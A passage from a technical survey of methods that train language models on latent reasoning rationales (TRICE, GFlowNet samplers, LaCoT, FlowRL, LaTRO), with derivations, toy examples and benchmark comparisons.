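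4. Take a gradient step that makes the stored rationales more likely, skipping any question whose stored rationale is still wrong.

This is rejection sampling spread over time. TRICE makes one attempt per visit and, until the next success, trains on the last one.

The initial rationales can come from a prompt that includes the answer. Phan and colleagues did this for one of their two benchmarks. On the other, GSM8K, rationales generated this way led to slower convergence and worse results, so the model wrote its first rationales without seeing the answer.

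### Why the memory holds posterior samples

The stored rationale is the state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chain is a valid sampler for the posterior if an update leaves the posterior unchanged.

If the model is fixed and the stored rationale is a sample from the posterior, the memory still holds a posterior sample after an update. With probability p(y|x), the new rationale is correct and replaces the stored one. A correct rationale from the model is a posterior sample by definition. If the new rationale is wrong, the old one stays. It is still a posterior sample, because whether it stays doesn't depend on its content, only on whether the new rationale is correct.

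The chain also replaces its initial rationale, even a bad one, the first time the model samples a rationale that leads to the correct answer. The initial rationale therefore survives k visits with probability (1 − p(y|x))^k. In the toy case, where the model is right 32% of the time, that is about 2% after ten visits.

Phan and colleagues derive the rule from a general recipe, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. When the proposals come from the model itself, the recipe is to accept a new rationale z̃ in place of z with probability

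min( 1, p(y|x,z̃) / p(y|x,z) )

If the text fully determines the answer, this reduces to accepting every correct proposal and never replacing a correct rationale with a wrong one. The general form also covers cases where it doesn't, such as an outline z followed by a summary y, where many summaries would fit the same outline.

The toy case can be used to test the general form, since its rationales lead to the right answer with probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose the chain has reached the posterior. It holds A with probability 0.219, the model proposes B with probability 0.25, and the chain always accepts, so it moves from A to B in 5.5% of updates. It holds B with probability 0.625, the model proposes A with probability 0.70, and the chain accepts with probability 0.1/0.8, so it also moves from B to A in 5.5% of updates. When the flow between every pair of rationales is equal in both directions,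 the updates leave the posterior unchanged.

All of this assumes a fixed model, but training changes the model at every step, so a stored rationale comes from the posterior of some earlier version. On GSM8K, TRICE ran for 5,000 steps with 128 of the 7,473 training questions in each, or about 86 visits per question. A question that the model solved 1% of the time throughout would have a 42% chance of never getting a new rationale. The hardest questions do get full weight, but it can fall on a single old text again and again. Phan and colleagues expect this bias to shrink as accuracy rises and the learning rate falls. (They kept the learning rate constant on GSM8K, so only the rise in accuracy would help there.)

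Methods without a memory always use fresh rationales, but a hard question loses weight whenever all its attempts fail. *SERA* (2026) addresses this by moving attempts from easy questions to hard ones within the same total budget.

### Learning from wrong rationales

The procedure so far ignores failed proposals, and its gradient estimates are noisier than necessary. The noise is easiest to see in a model that always answers correctly. Its log-likelihood is zero, the maximum, so the true gradient is also zero. Yet each step would still push the model toward whichever correct rationale it had just written, and these pushes cancel only on average.

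Phan and colleagues reduce the noise with a control variate, a random quantity with a known mean of zero that tends to rise and fall with the estimate. Subtracting it leaves the estimate's mean unchanged but can lower its variance. Here the control variate is the gradient of the new proposal's log-probability. It averages to zero over the model's own samples, because probabilities always add up to 1 and raising some must lower others. The new estimate is

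ĝ = ∇ log p(z′|x) − b · ∇ log p(z̃|x)

where z̃ is the proposal, z′ is the rationale in memory after the update, and b is a number between 0 and 1. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with the coefficient of a KL penalty.)

If the proposal is correct, z′ and z̃ are the same text, and the update shrinks to 1 − b times its former size. If the proposal is wrong, the update makes the stored rationale more likely and the failed one less likely, with the second effect scaled by b.

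Setting b to the model's accuracy π is close to optimal when accuracy is high. At 95% accuracy, 95 of 100 updates shrink to a twentieth of their size, which divides their variance by 400, while the other five remain large. The remaining variance is proportional to 1 − π as accuracy approaches 1, so it is zero for a perfect model.

By the paper's formula, if the gradients of all proposals vary about as much as those of the correct ones, the control variate leaves roughly 1 − π² of the original variance, where π is the accuracy. This is 10% at an accuracy of 95%, but 90% at the toy model's 32%. When nearly all rationales are wrong, the wrong ones give little information about how to produce a correct one. An estimate built only from wrong rationales would have a variance proportional to 1/π² at low accuracy, a factor of 10,000 at 1%.

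In practice, b is the success rate on the other questions in the batch. Excluding the current question keeps b independent of that question's proposal, which the zero-mean argument requires. A wrong proposal requires two gradients instead of one, so TRICE computes only a random subset of the gradients, favouring those with large coefficients and reweighting them to keep the mean correct.

Two papers from 2026 use the same construction. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* takes the average gradient over a question's successful attempts and subtracts the average over all its attempts. *RL2ML* starts from the same identity, which equates the posterior average with the log-likelihood gradient. Both use a fixed number of new attempts instead of TRICE's memory.

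### Experiments with PaLM 2-M

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They used prompt tuning, which trains a sequence of vectors placed in front of the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The vectors started as the encoding of a few worked examples. In the main runs, the model had written these examples itself and the researchers kept ones that reached the right answer, so the method needed no human-written rationales.

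The two benchmarks were GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 tasks on subjects such as logic, counting and wordplay. Most of these tasks had 150 training and 100 test questions.

The baselines also used prompt tuning. Rejection sampling drew four fresh rationales per question and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. Supervised tuning used GSM8K's human-written rationales, and direct tuning trained the model to answer without a rationale.

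| Accuracy in % | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 40 | BIG-Bench Hard, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tuning | 19.4 | not applicable | 70.4 |
| STaR | 53.5 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| Supervised rationales | 58.6 | 73.8 | not run |
| TRICE without control variate | 72.8 | 81.5 | 67.8 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 82.3 | 72.8 |
| TRICE, human-written starting examples | 77.7 | 86.6 | 76.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9 | 87.0 | 64.6 |

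Rejection sampling beat the main version of TRICE on GSM8K by 3.2 points with greedy decoding (taking the most likely token each time) and by 4.7 points with voting. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists rejection sampling among the baselines that TRICE outperformed.

The authors argue that rejection sampling uses compute inefficiently because it makes four attempts per question, so with the same compute per step it covers only a quarter as many questions as TRICE. They say this leads to slower convergence, worse final results, or both. On GSM8K, rejection sampling did converge more slowly, taking much longer to reach a high training accuracy, but it ended with better test accuracy than TRICE. On BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE led by 8.2 points.

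The GSM8K result is also some evidence against giving hard questions full weight, because rejection sampling did best while largely ignoring them. With four fresh attempts, a question that the model solves 1% of the time contributes to only about 4% of the rejection-sampling steps that include it. However, the two methods used different learning rates, because rejection sampling became unstable at TRICE's rate and ran at a tenth of it. TRICE's score also rose by 3 points when it started from human-written examples, so details of the set-up mattered about as much as the choice between the two methods.

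TRICE has a clearer advantage over STaR. By the end of training, it had a correct rationale for 98.8% of the training questions on both benchmarks, compared with 80.2% for STaR on GSM8K and 91.6% on BIG-Bench Hard. STaR trains for many steps on one set of rationales, and seems to have memorised them here. On 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, its final training loss was below 0.01 nats per rationale, so it reproduced a whole rationale with a probability of about 99%. The next round of greedy decoding would then produce the same rationales. TRICE generates a new rationale each time it visits a question, so it has less opportunity to memorise one.

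TRICE also beat training on human rationales, by 16 points. To explain the gap, Phan and colleagues suggest that much of supervised training goes toward learning style, since specifying how a person words an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself. The supervised model also overfitted badly, and they stopped its training after 1,000 steps.

The control variate added 5 points on BIG-Bench Hard. Without it, TRICE would have scored lower than direct tuning. More than a third of the gain came from one task, Web of Lies, where accuracy rose from 51% to 99%. On GSM8K the gain was 1.9 points.

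TRICE failed badly on one task, multistep arithmetic, where it scored 2%. Direct tuning scored 49%, and TRICE with human-written starting examples scored 59%. Phan and colleagues do not explain the failure, but the memory may have contributed. On BIG-Bench Hard, the first stored rationales came from a prompt containing the answer. If the model's own attempts almost never succeed, those first rationales stay in memory, and the model keeps training on text it could write only because it had seen the answer.

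### Two failures of a learned guide

One could train a guide, q(z|x,y), to write a rationale that leads to the known correct answer, rather than wait for a proposal that happens to reach it. A perfect guide would sample directly from the posterior. Phan and colleagues tried this with the reweighted wake-sleep algorithm but abandoned it after two failures.

In reweighted wake-sleep, the guide generates several rationales for a question. Each correct rationale gets an importance weight, p(z|x) / q(z|x,y), which corrects for sampling from the guide rather than the model. The algorithm normalises the weights to sum to 1, then trains both the model and the guide on the weighted rationales.

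In some runs the rationales shrank until they were empty. The importance weight is a product with one factor per token, the ratio of the model's probability for that token to the guide's. When the two disagree, most factors are a little below 1 and a few are far above it. If a typical factor is 0.98, a rationale of 100 tokens gets a weight of 0.13 and one of 20 tokens gets 0.67, five times as much. Over infinitely many samples the rare large factors would make up the difference, but a handful of samples seldom includes any. Both the model and the guide therefore learn to write shorter rationales, as long as these are still correct often enough.

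KL divergence explains this bias. The average of log(p/q) over the guide's samples is −KL(q ‖ p), and the divergence accumulates token by token. A longer rationale has more tokens on which the guide can differ from the model, so its weight is typically lower.

Careful initialisation and tuning of the learning rate sometimes prevented the collapse, but then the guide learned to write almost exactly what the model would have written without the answer, mistakes included, and add the right answer at the end.

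The paper's example is a GSM8K question in which a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The correct profit is $70,000. The guide treated 150% of $80,000 as the house's new value instead of the increase in value, and calculated 120,000 − 130,000 = −10,000. It then gave 70,000 as its final answer. The model, which had not seen the answer, wrote nearly the same reasoning and answered −10,000.

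Phan and colleagues measured the KL divergence from guide to model separately for the reasoning and the final answer section. In one run, it was about 0.61 nats for the reasoning and about 42.5 nats for the answer section. The guide had hardly changed the reasoning, but its answer sections were typically some 10^18 times less likely under the model than under the guide.

A guide that pastes in the answer is far from the posterior. As with STaR's filter, a guide that matched the posterior would have a total divergence of only −log p(y|x), which is 13.8 nats even for a question the model solves once in a million attempts. Pasting in the answer is a terrible strategy by the KL measure, so the objective can't have favoured it. Normalising the weights may have hidden the problem. If every sample in a group has a pasted answer, the raw weights are all tiny, but they still add up to 1 after normalisation,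 and training proceeds as if the samples were good.

TRICE's proposals come from a model that has not seen the answer, so it cannot copy the answer in this way. Later methods again use guides that see the answer, with different safeguards. Hu and colleagues also describe alternating between sampling rationales from the posterior and raising their likelihood, but they train a sampler to do the sampling step.

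### What limits drift without a frozen prior

TRICE's prior changes with the model during training, so nothing in the objective keeps the model close to where it started. In the toy case, a model that always wrote the odd-looking rationale C and then the right answer would have a log-likelihood of zero, the same as one that always wrote the sound rationale B and then the right answer.

Which of these a model ends up with depends on the path of training. An exact update on a single question would move the model to the base model's posterior and stop there, because accuracy would be perfect and the gradient zero. Of all the distributions that always give the right answer, this posterior has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, 1.139 nats in the toy case. C's share would be 15.6%. In the earlier example, C rose to 95% over twenty rounds under the assumption that rationale A keeps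 leading to wrong answers. TRICE trains the answer together with the reasoning, so A could come to give the right answer every time.

Real training only approximates such a step, but a more general result also suggests that it will be cautious. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that fitting a model exactly to its own successes maximises a first-order estimate of the improvement within a limit on the chi-squared divergence from the current model. This divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. Ignoring constant factors, an output with a probability of one in a million can rise to about one in a thousand within a fixed chi-squared limit, but to several in a hundred within a fixed KL limit. However, the limit in each round of training is relative to the model at the start of that round. Russo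 leaves open what happens over many rounds and notes that progress could stall if the model collapses onto a narrow set of outputs.

TRICE also had some practical restraints. Prompt tuning left PaLM 2-M's weights unchanged, so removing the trained vectors restores the original model. Phan and colleagues capped rationales at 1.25 times the length of the longest starting example, and the control variate makes the updates smaller as accuracy rises. Although prompt tuning limits which parameters can change, a few trained vectors can still change the output a great deal, as with the guide that pasted in answers, which was itself a tuned prompt.

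*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* later trained whole networks on nearly the same gradient, again without a KL penalty, using two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and 1,000 steps on mathematics problems. The researchers then measured how often at least one of many attempts at a problem succeeds, a rate that falls if a model loses useful variety. The trained models beat both the base models and versions trained with GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. Training on the log-likelihood can therefore preserve a variety of successful approaches without a frozen prior, although this measure does not show whether the rationales remain readable or sound.

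Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the quality of their rationales either. Their appendix includes correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. One GSM8K question is about the length of Samantha's last name, which depends on the length of the name Grey. The trained model counted five letters instead of four and later left out the step of adding two letters back, but the mistakes cancelled and it gave the correct answer, 7. They found such cases much less often on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions are multiple-choice and easier to guess. They did not report the KL divergence of the trained model's rationales from the base model's, and they did not test full fine-tuning or other model sizes.

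## Amortised inference: learning to sample from a frozen model's posterior

TRICE relies on the model reaching the right answer by itself, which takes many attempts on hard questions. Hu and colleagues instead trained a second copy of the language model, the sampler, to write each rationale with the probability it has under the base model's posterior. The base model stays frozen and scores text. This approach is called amortised inference because the slow search for good rationales happens once, during training, and afterwards drawing a sample takes no more computation than ordinary text generation.

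On reasoning tasks, the sampler reads only the question, and the answer is used to score its rationales during training. The trained sampler can therefore write rationales for new questions without being given their answers. The frozen model then reads the question and the rationale and gives the answer.

### Sampling in proportion to a reward

The training method comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which researchers had used for problems such as molecule discovery, where many good candidates are more useful than one. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) explains that a GFlowNet builds an object step by step, and that training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to a positive score called its reward. The rewards need not add up to 1, which suits posteriors because the joint probability of a question, rationale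 and answer differs from the posterior only by an unknown constant factor.

Hu and colleagues therefore use the frozen model's joint probability as the reward. If we leave out the probability of the question itself, the rewards in the toy case are 0.07 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.05 for C, and sampling in proportion to these rewards reproduces the posterior. A model that maximises the same reward writes B every time.

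Hu and colleagues illustrate the contrast by asking GPT-J for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Before fine-tuning, the model strongly favoured some numbers. They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method), giving every valid number the same reward. The model learned to write valid numbers, but the skew remained because equal rewards don't favour any valid number over another. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 nats to about 0.0001.

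### The balance condition

Let the flow F of a partial rationale be the total reward of all complete rationales that begin with it. A sampler q writes every rationale in proportion to its reward if, at each point, it divides the flow correctly among the possible next tokens. For a text of i tokens and its continuation to j tokens, this means

F(z_1…i) · q(z_i+1…j | z_1…i) = F(z_1…j)

The flow is another sum over countless texts. Hu and colleagues avoid computing it by letting a rationale stop after any token. Stopping is then one of the options among which the flow divides, so R(z_1…i) = F(z_1…i) · q(stop | z_1…i), where R is the reward for stopping there. Dividing by the stopping probability gives F, and every quantity in the balance condition becomes computable. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, added up over all pairs of positions in a rationale of n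 tokens:

L(z) = Σ_{0≤i<j≤n} ( log [ R(z_1…i) · q(z_i+1…j | z_1…i) · q(stop | z_1…j) / ( R(z_1…j) · q(stop | z_1…i) ) ] )²

Suppose a rationale can stop after one word, for a reward of 0.02, or add a particular second word and then stop, for a reward of 0.06. The flow after the first word is the sum of these rewards, 0.08, so the sampler should stop there a quarter of the time. If it stops half the time, the ratio is (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.06 × 0.5), or 1/3, and the loss is 1.21. If it stops a quarter of the time, the ratio is 1 and the loss is zero.

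This is a version of subtrajectory balance, from *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022). The original has a setting that shifts weight between short and long stretches of text. At one extreme, only steps between neighbouring tokens count. At the other, only the complete text does, which gives a simpler loss called trajectory balance:

L(z) = ( log Z + log q(z) − log R(z) )²

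where Z is the sum of all rewards. Hu and colleagues weight every stretch equally.

### One training step

In their experiment on film reviews, a step goes as follows:

1. Draw eight labelled reviews and collect 64 rationales for each. These come from the current sampler, from the sampler at a different temperature, and from a replay buffer that stores earlier rationales with high rewards.
2. Append the answer to each rationale, and to every shortened version of it, and have the frozen model compute the joint probabilities.
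3. Compute the sampler's token and stopping probabilities for the same texts.
4. Take a gradient step on the loss. This changes only the sampler, and only a set of small matrices added to its weights (a technique called LoRA).

The buffer starts with rationales that the base model wrote after seeing the label. As training produces better ones, they replace those with the lowest rewards.

### The same optimum as a KL penalty at β = 1

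KL-penalised training has the same optimum when its reward is the log-probability of the answer and β = 1, by the Bayesian equivalence of Korbak and colleagues. On fresh samples, the average update is also the same. *Trajectory balance* (2022) derives this up to a constant factor, and Whitammer and colleagues prove a more general version. In the toy case, a sampler that still matches the prior has errors of +1.163 for A, −0.916 for B and −1.139 for C. Both methods lower A's probability and raise those of B and C in proportion to these errors.

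The methods differ in how they handle samples from another source, such as an older version of the model. The KL-penalised objective is an average over the current model's own outputs, so other samples need importance weights, as in reweighted wake-sleep. If the current model gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the source gave it, the weight is about 14,000, and a few such samples can outweigh the rest. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) identifies the resulting variance as the main obstacle to off-policy training with reverse KL. The balance loss does not need these weights. Its error is zero for every rationale when the model matches the posterior, so the optimum is the same for any source that covers the whole posterior.

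This property allows Hu and colleagues to use a replay buffer. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) use it to divide the work between machines. Some machines continually add solutions to a shared buffer while another trains on them. Their tests included a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, and they report that training ran at least four times faster.

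In practice, the two methods differ little. A policy gradient gives the same update as trajectory balance, up to a constant factor, if its score includes the KL penalty computed with the current model's probabilities, its baseline is log Z, and it omits the importance weights on old samples. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, report that the developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models trained them with a squared loss of this kind. The reference was the model that had generated the samples, so the prior changed during training. Tiapkin and Naumov (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, recast GFlowNet training in general as reinforcement learning with an entropy term.

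The squared loss does not itself protect against collapse. Fawkes and Hartford point out that it inherits the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, so a sampler that cannot represent the whole posterior may still drop parts of it. Any protection comes from the target, which spreads probability over many rationales, and from training on exploratory samples.

### Results on film reviews and arithmetic

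Hu and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned GPT-J with 6 billion parameters on two reasoning tasks. In SUBJ, the model classifies a sentence about a film as objective or subjective. The rationale completes the phrase "This review is" and has at most five tokens. At test time, the sampler generates ten rationales, and the majority answer becomes the prediction. The untrained model scored 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

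| SUBJ, accuracy in % | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Fine-tuned on labels | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet sampler | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet sampler, then fine-tuned base model | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| GFlowNet sampler without initial buffer | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |

The sampler helped with 10 or 20 labels, but ordinary fine-tuning had caught up by 50. The fourth row shows results after one round of expectation-maximisation, which fine-tunes the previously frozen base model on the sampler's rationales and the known answers. This changed accuracy by +3.8, −2.4 and +2.2 points. With three runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 2.2 points, these changes are weak evidence that the extra step helps.

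The rationales have little substance. The most common rationale for objective sentences was "about a factual event", which nearly restates the label. The most common for subjective sentences was "about a movie review", which made up 26% of their rationales but also 7% of the rationales for objective sentences.

In the arithmetic task, the model adds and subtracts a few single-digit numbers with a calculator that handles two numbers at a time, so it must work out 9 + 4 − 8 in two steps, 9 + 4 = 13 and then 13 − 8 = 5. Training used 1,000 questions with answers, plus 50 worked solutions placed in the buffer at the start. All training problems had three or four numbers.

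| Arithmetic, accuracy in % | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet, 50 solutions in the buffer | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, 10 solutions in the buffer | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| GFlowNet, none in the buffer | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

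With 50 solutions in the buffer, the sampler beat every baseline by a wide margin, even on sums longer than any in training. Without them, it did worse than PPO. This is good evidence that the loss can learn from samples from other sources, but it also means the sampler could not find good rationales on its own.

Hu and colleagues say PPO failed because the reward was wrong. The frozen model gives high probability to text that merely repeats the question. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the PPO-trained model repeated the expression, which had a log reward of −2.39, while the correct working had a log reward of −11.72. They think the GFlowNet succeeded because matching the whole distribution makes it robust to errors in the reward.

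These numbers don't fit that explanation well. A gap of 9.33 nats makes the repeated expression about 11,000 times as probable as the correct working under the posterior, so a sampler that matched the posterior exactly would almost never write the correct working. The actual target was even more lopsided, because training lowered the reward's temperature to 0.5, which squares the ratio. The sampler probably did well because the 50 solutions kept it near good rationales and it never fully converged. PPO also didn't test KL-penalised training at β = 1, since its coefficient started at 0.2 and adapted from there.

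Posterior sampling is only as good as the frozen model's probabilities. When computing the arithmetic reward, Hu and colleagues put three worked examples before the question because without them the model sometimes gave wrong rationales very high probability. They acknowledge that their method improves inference but doesn't change the model's knowledge.

### Visual reasoning with hundreds of tokens

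The arithmetic rationales had at most 20 tokens. This loss takes more compute as rationales get longer, because the frozen model must evaluate the answer again after every possible stopping point. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) extended the method to questions about images, with rationales of up to 700 tokens. They built the resulting model, LaCoT, on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model.

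The method computes the reward only at every eighth token and interpolates linearly in between, which reduces about 700 evaluations to about 90. The approximation is good if the log reward changes smoothly. When a single token determines the answer, such as the result of a calculation, interpolation gives part of its credit to neighbouring tokens.

Their frozen model is a later checkpoint, which they had first fine-tuned on 250,000 examples with rationales. This should make its probabilities a better guide to quality than GPT-J's, but it also means the prior comes partly from the models that wrote those rationales.

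Sun and colleagues also added a filter to the sampling step because unrestricted exploration led to meaningless text. For each question, the sampler generates six rationales, and the filter compares their log rewards with that of a reference rationale from a stronger model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. If the reference has a log reward of −100, the filter at first accepts any rationale above −150, but by step 50 it accepts only those above −100.

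They present the filter as a replacement for the KL penalty, which they say restricts exploration. However, the joint probability still contains the prior, so the reward still pulls the model toward the reference model. The filter also removes the guarantee of an exact posterior, because the loss no longer covers rationales that score below the reference.

LaCoT answers a question by sampling N rationales, each followed by an answer, and picking the answer with the highest estimated marginal likelihood. This rule is called BiN (Bayesian inference over N latent rationales). The estimate averages, over the samples, the joint probability of rationale and answer divided by their length. This counts probability twice, as the weighted votes in the self-consistency experiments did. Sun and colleagues compared BiN with best-of-N rather than with a plain majority vote, which would have been the natural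 comparison. Best-of-N here picks the single answer with the highest length-normalised log-likelihood.

| 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy in % | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63.7 | 38.2 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuned on rationales | 62.7 | 38.7 | 50.6 |
| Fine-tuned on rationales, with BiN | 64.4 | 38.9 | 51.6 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 36.8 | 47.9 |
| LaCoT with best-of-N | 62.2 | 26.5 | 47.3 |
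| LaCoT with BiN | 68.4 | 43.3 or 39.7 | 54.9 |

MathVista and MathVerse test mathematics with diagrams, and MMMU covers college subjects. (Sun and colleagues give both MathVerse figures for LaCoT in different places.) The 3-billion-parameter version improved most on MathVerse, from 26.1% to 40.0%. On MathVision, which uses real competition problems, both versions scored half a percentage point lower.

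The fairest test of the training compares the two rows with BiN, where it adds 4.0 points on MathVista and 3.3 on MMMU. With best-of-N, LaCoT scored below the original Qwen2.5-VL on all three benchmarks, so the overall gain depends heavily on the rule for choosing answers. Some of LaCoT's 5.8-point lead over GRPO on MathVista probably comes from BiN, because the GRPO score does not appear to use it.

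The training was also slow. Sun and colleagues report that GRPO and GFlowNet training on 3,000 examples took 120 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 30 hours for fine-tuning on 250,000.

### Rationales of thousands of tokens

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains on rationales of up to 8,000 tokens. It applies trajectory balance to complete texts instead of scoring partial ones. The reward comes from checking the final answer, and the base model is the prior. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, and at this length the gradients exploded, so *FlowRL* divides the log-probabilities by the number of tokens.

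This stabilises training but changes the target. If the error is zero for every response and all responses have L tokens, then

log q(z) − log π₀(z) = L · ( r(z)/β − log Z )

which is the optimum for a KL coefficient of β/L, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues multiply the reward by 15, equivalent to β = 1/15. At 1,000 tokens, the effective coefficient is 1/15,000, so the prior has very little influence on the optimum. A few hundred training steps may stop well short of it, and how far the trained rationales move from the base model is a separate question.

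A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with this loss averaged 35.6% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 32.5% when trained with GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 48.4% and 38.3%. Removing the importance weights cut the smaller model's average to 26.7%, although the loss does not need them in theory. That theory concerns where the optimum lies and gives little indication of how well a short training run approaches it.

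FlowRL also trains a small network to predict log Z for each question. When Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, replaced the network's output with random numbers, the average score was 36.2%, slightly higher than with the network's predictions. An accurate estimate of Z therefore cannot explain FlowRL's lead over GRPO. *GFlowRL* instead estimates log Z by averaging log R − log q over the responses already sampled for the question. When R is the joint probability, that average estimates the ELBO. With this change and a limit on extreme errors, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 40.9%, and a language-model judge rated its solutions much more varied than GRPO's.

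The simpler method also worked on Qwen3-235B, where FlowRL failed to converge. The model averaged 83.4% after 30 steps of training with it, compared with 82.4% after 100 steps of GRPO and 81.3% before training.

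## LaTRO: the variational bound with the base model as prior

Latent Reasoning Optimization (LaTRO), which Chen and colleagues at Salesforce released in November 2024, trains a single model to write the rationale and then give the answer. GFlowNet training instead freezes the base model and trains a second copy to write the rationales. LaTRO implements the ELBO almost literally, with the base model as the prior and a KL penalty that keeps the trained model's rationales close to the base model's.

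### From the bound to a single model

Chen and colleagues start from a bound with a frozen prior:

log Σ_z π₀(z|x) · π_θ(y|x,z) ≥ E_q[log π_θ(y|x,z)] − KL(q ‖ π₀(z|x))

Here π₀ is the base model, π_θ is the model in training, and q is any distribution that writes rationales from the question. They mention three ways to get q. One could use expectation-maximisation or train a separate model to act as q. They choose the third and simplest way, which is to use π_θ itself. The objective becomes

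J(θ) = E[log π_θ(y|x,z)] − β · KL(π_θ(z|x) ‖ π₀(z|x))

where the average is over rationales that π_θ writes. The bound has β = 1. The coefficient first appears when they derive the gradient, where they allow any value from zero up.

The best q for a question is the posterior, which depends on the answer, but π_θ is conditioned only on the question. In principle, this is not a limitation on the training set, where each question has one answer, so a flexible enough model could learn the right posterior for each question. On new questions, it has to generalise. The advantage of this choice is that people use the trained model itself afterwards, and it can't attach a known answer to bad reasoning, as the guide in the TRICE experiments did.

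### Which model the bound describes

The left-hand side of the bound is the log-probability of the right answer when π₀ generates the rationale and π_θ generates the answer. Chen and colleagues label it log π_θ(y|x), but it equals π_θ's own log-likelihood only before training starts. After training, π_θ generates the rationale too, so its probability of the right answer is Σ_z π_θ(z|x) · π_θ(y|x,z).

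*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction when comparing LaTRO with the method of Tang and colleagues, which uses the current model as the prior. The paper also says that LaTRO samples its rationales from the fixed reference model. This is true of the likelihood in the bound, but during training π_θ generates every rationale.

J turns out to bound the trained model's likelihood as well. Its first term is the simple bound that Tang and colleagues use, and subtracting a KL penalty can only lower it. This holds for every β from zero up, including the values below 1 for which J no longer bounds the likelihood under the base model's rationales. The toy case with rationales A, B and C shows both comparisons, if the answer probabilities stay fixed and the rationales reach their optimum:

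| β | Best value of J | Log-likelihood, base model's rationales | Log-likelihood, trained model's rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.139 | −1.139 | −0.388 |
| 0.25 | −0.470 | −1.139 | −0.145 |
| 0.05 | −0.147 | −1.139 | −0.011 |

So for the model that people end up using, J would be a valid and tighter bound without the KL term. The penalty has to be justified by its effect on the rationales.

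### The reward for a rationale

LaTRO scores each rationale with

r(z) = log π_θ(y|x,z) − β · log[π_θ(z|x) / π₀(z|x)]

The first term is the log-probability of the right answer given the rationale. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the answer, with no need to sample an answer or check it. The second term penalizes rationales that have become more likely than they were under the base model, and this penalty averages β times the KL divergence. It covers only the rationale, so it does not constrain how the model answers.

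A training step goes as follows:

1. For each question, the model writes K rationales at temperature 1 without seeing the answer. A rationale ends when the model stops or begins an answer phrase such as "The answer is", or at a limit of L tokens.
2. The program appends the right answer to each rationale and computes r(z), using π_θ and a frozen copy of the base model.
3. Rationales that ran into the length limit lose a further 2 points. This equals the loss of reward when the answer becomes 7.4 times less likely.
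4. The program compares each reward with the others for the same question and updates the weights.

The log-probability of the right answer can distinguish between rationales even when every sampled answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.001 after each of three rationales and 0.01 after a fourth. A checker that looked at one sampled answer per rationale would find all four wrong about 99% of the time and give them the same score. LaTRO's first term scores the fourth rationale 2.3 nats higher than the others. The difference may reflect better reasoning, or only that the text happens to mention the right number.

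### The leave-one-out baseline

Log-probabilities are never positive, so if the raw rewards weighted the update, nearly every sampled rationale would become less likely, good ones included. The pushes would come out right on average, but only over many samples. LaTRO therefore subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the other K − 1 rationales for the question:

A_k = r_k − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠k} r_j

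The result is called the advantage. Take three invented rationales, with β = 0.05:

| Rationale | Log-probability of the answer | Log-ratio to the base model | Reward | Mean of the other two | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 4 | −0.4 | −2.05 | +1.65 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 2 | −1.1 | −1.70 | +0.60 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | −0.75 | −2.25 |

The update makes the first two rationales more likely and the third less likely. With β = 1, the first rationale's reward would drop to −4.2 and its advantage to −1.2. The update would then make that rationale less likely, even though it best predicts the answer, because the model already writes it far more often than the base model does.

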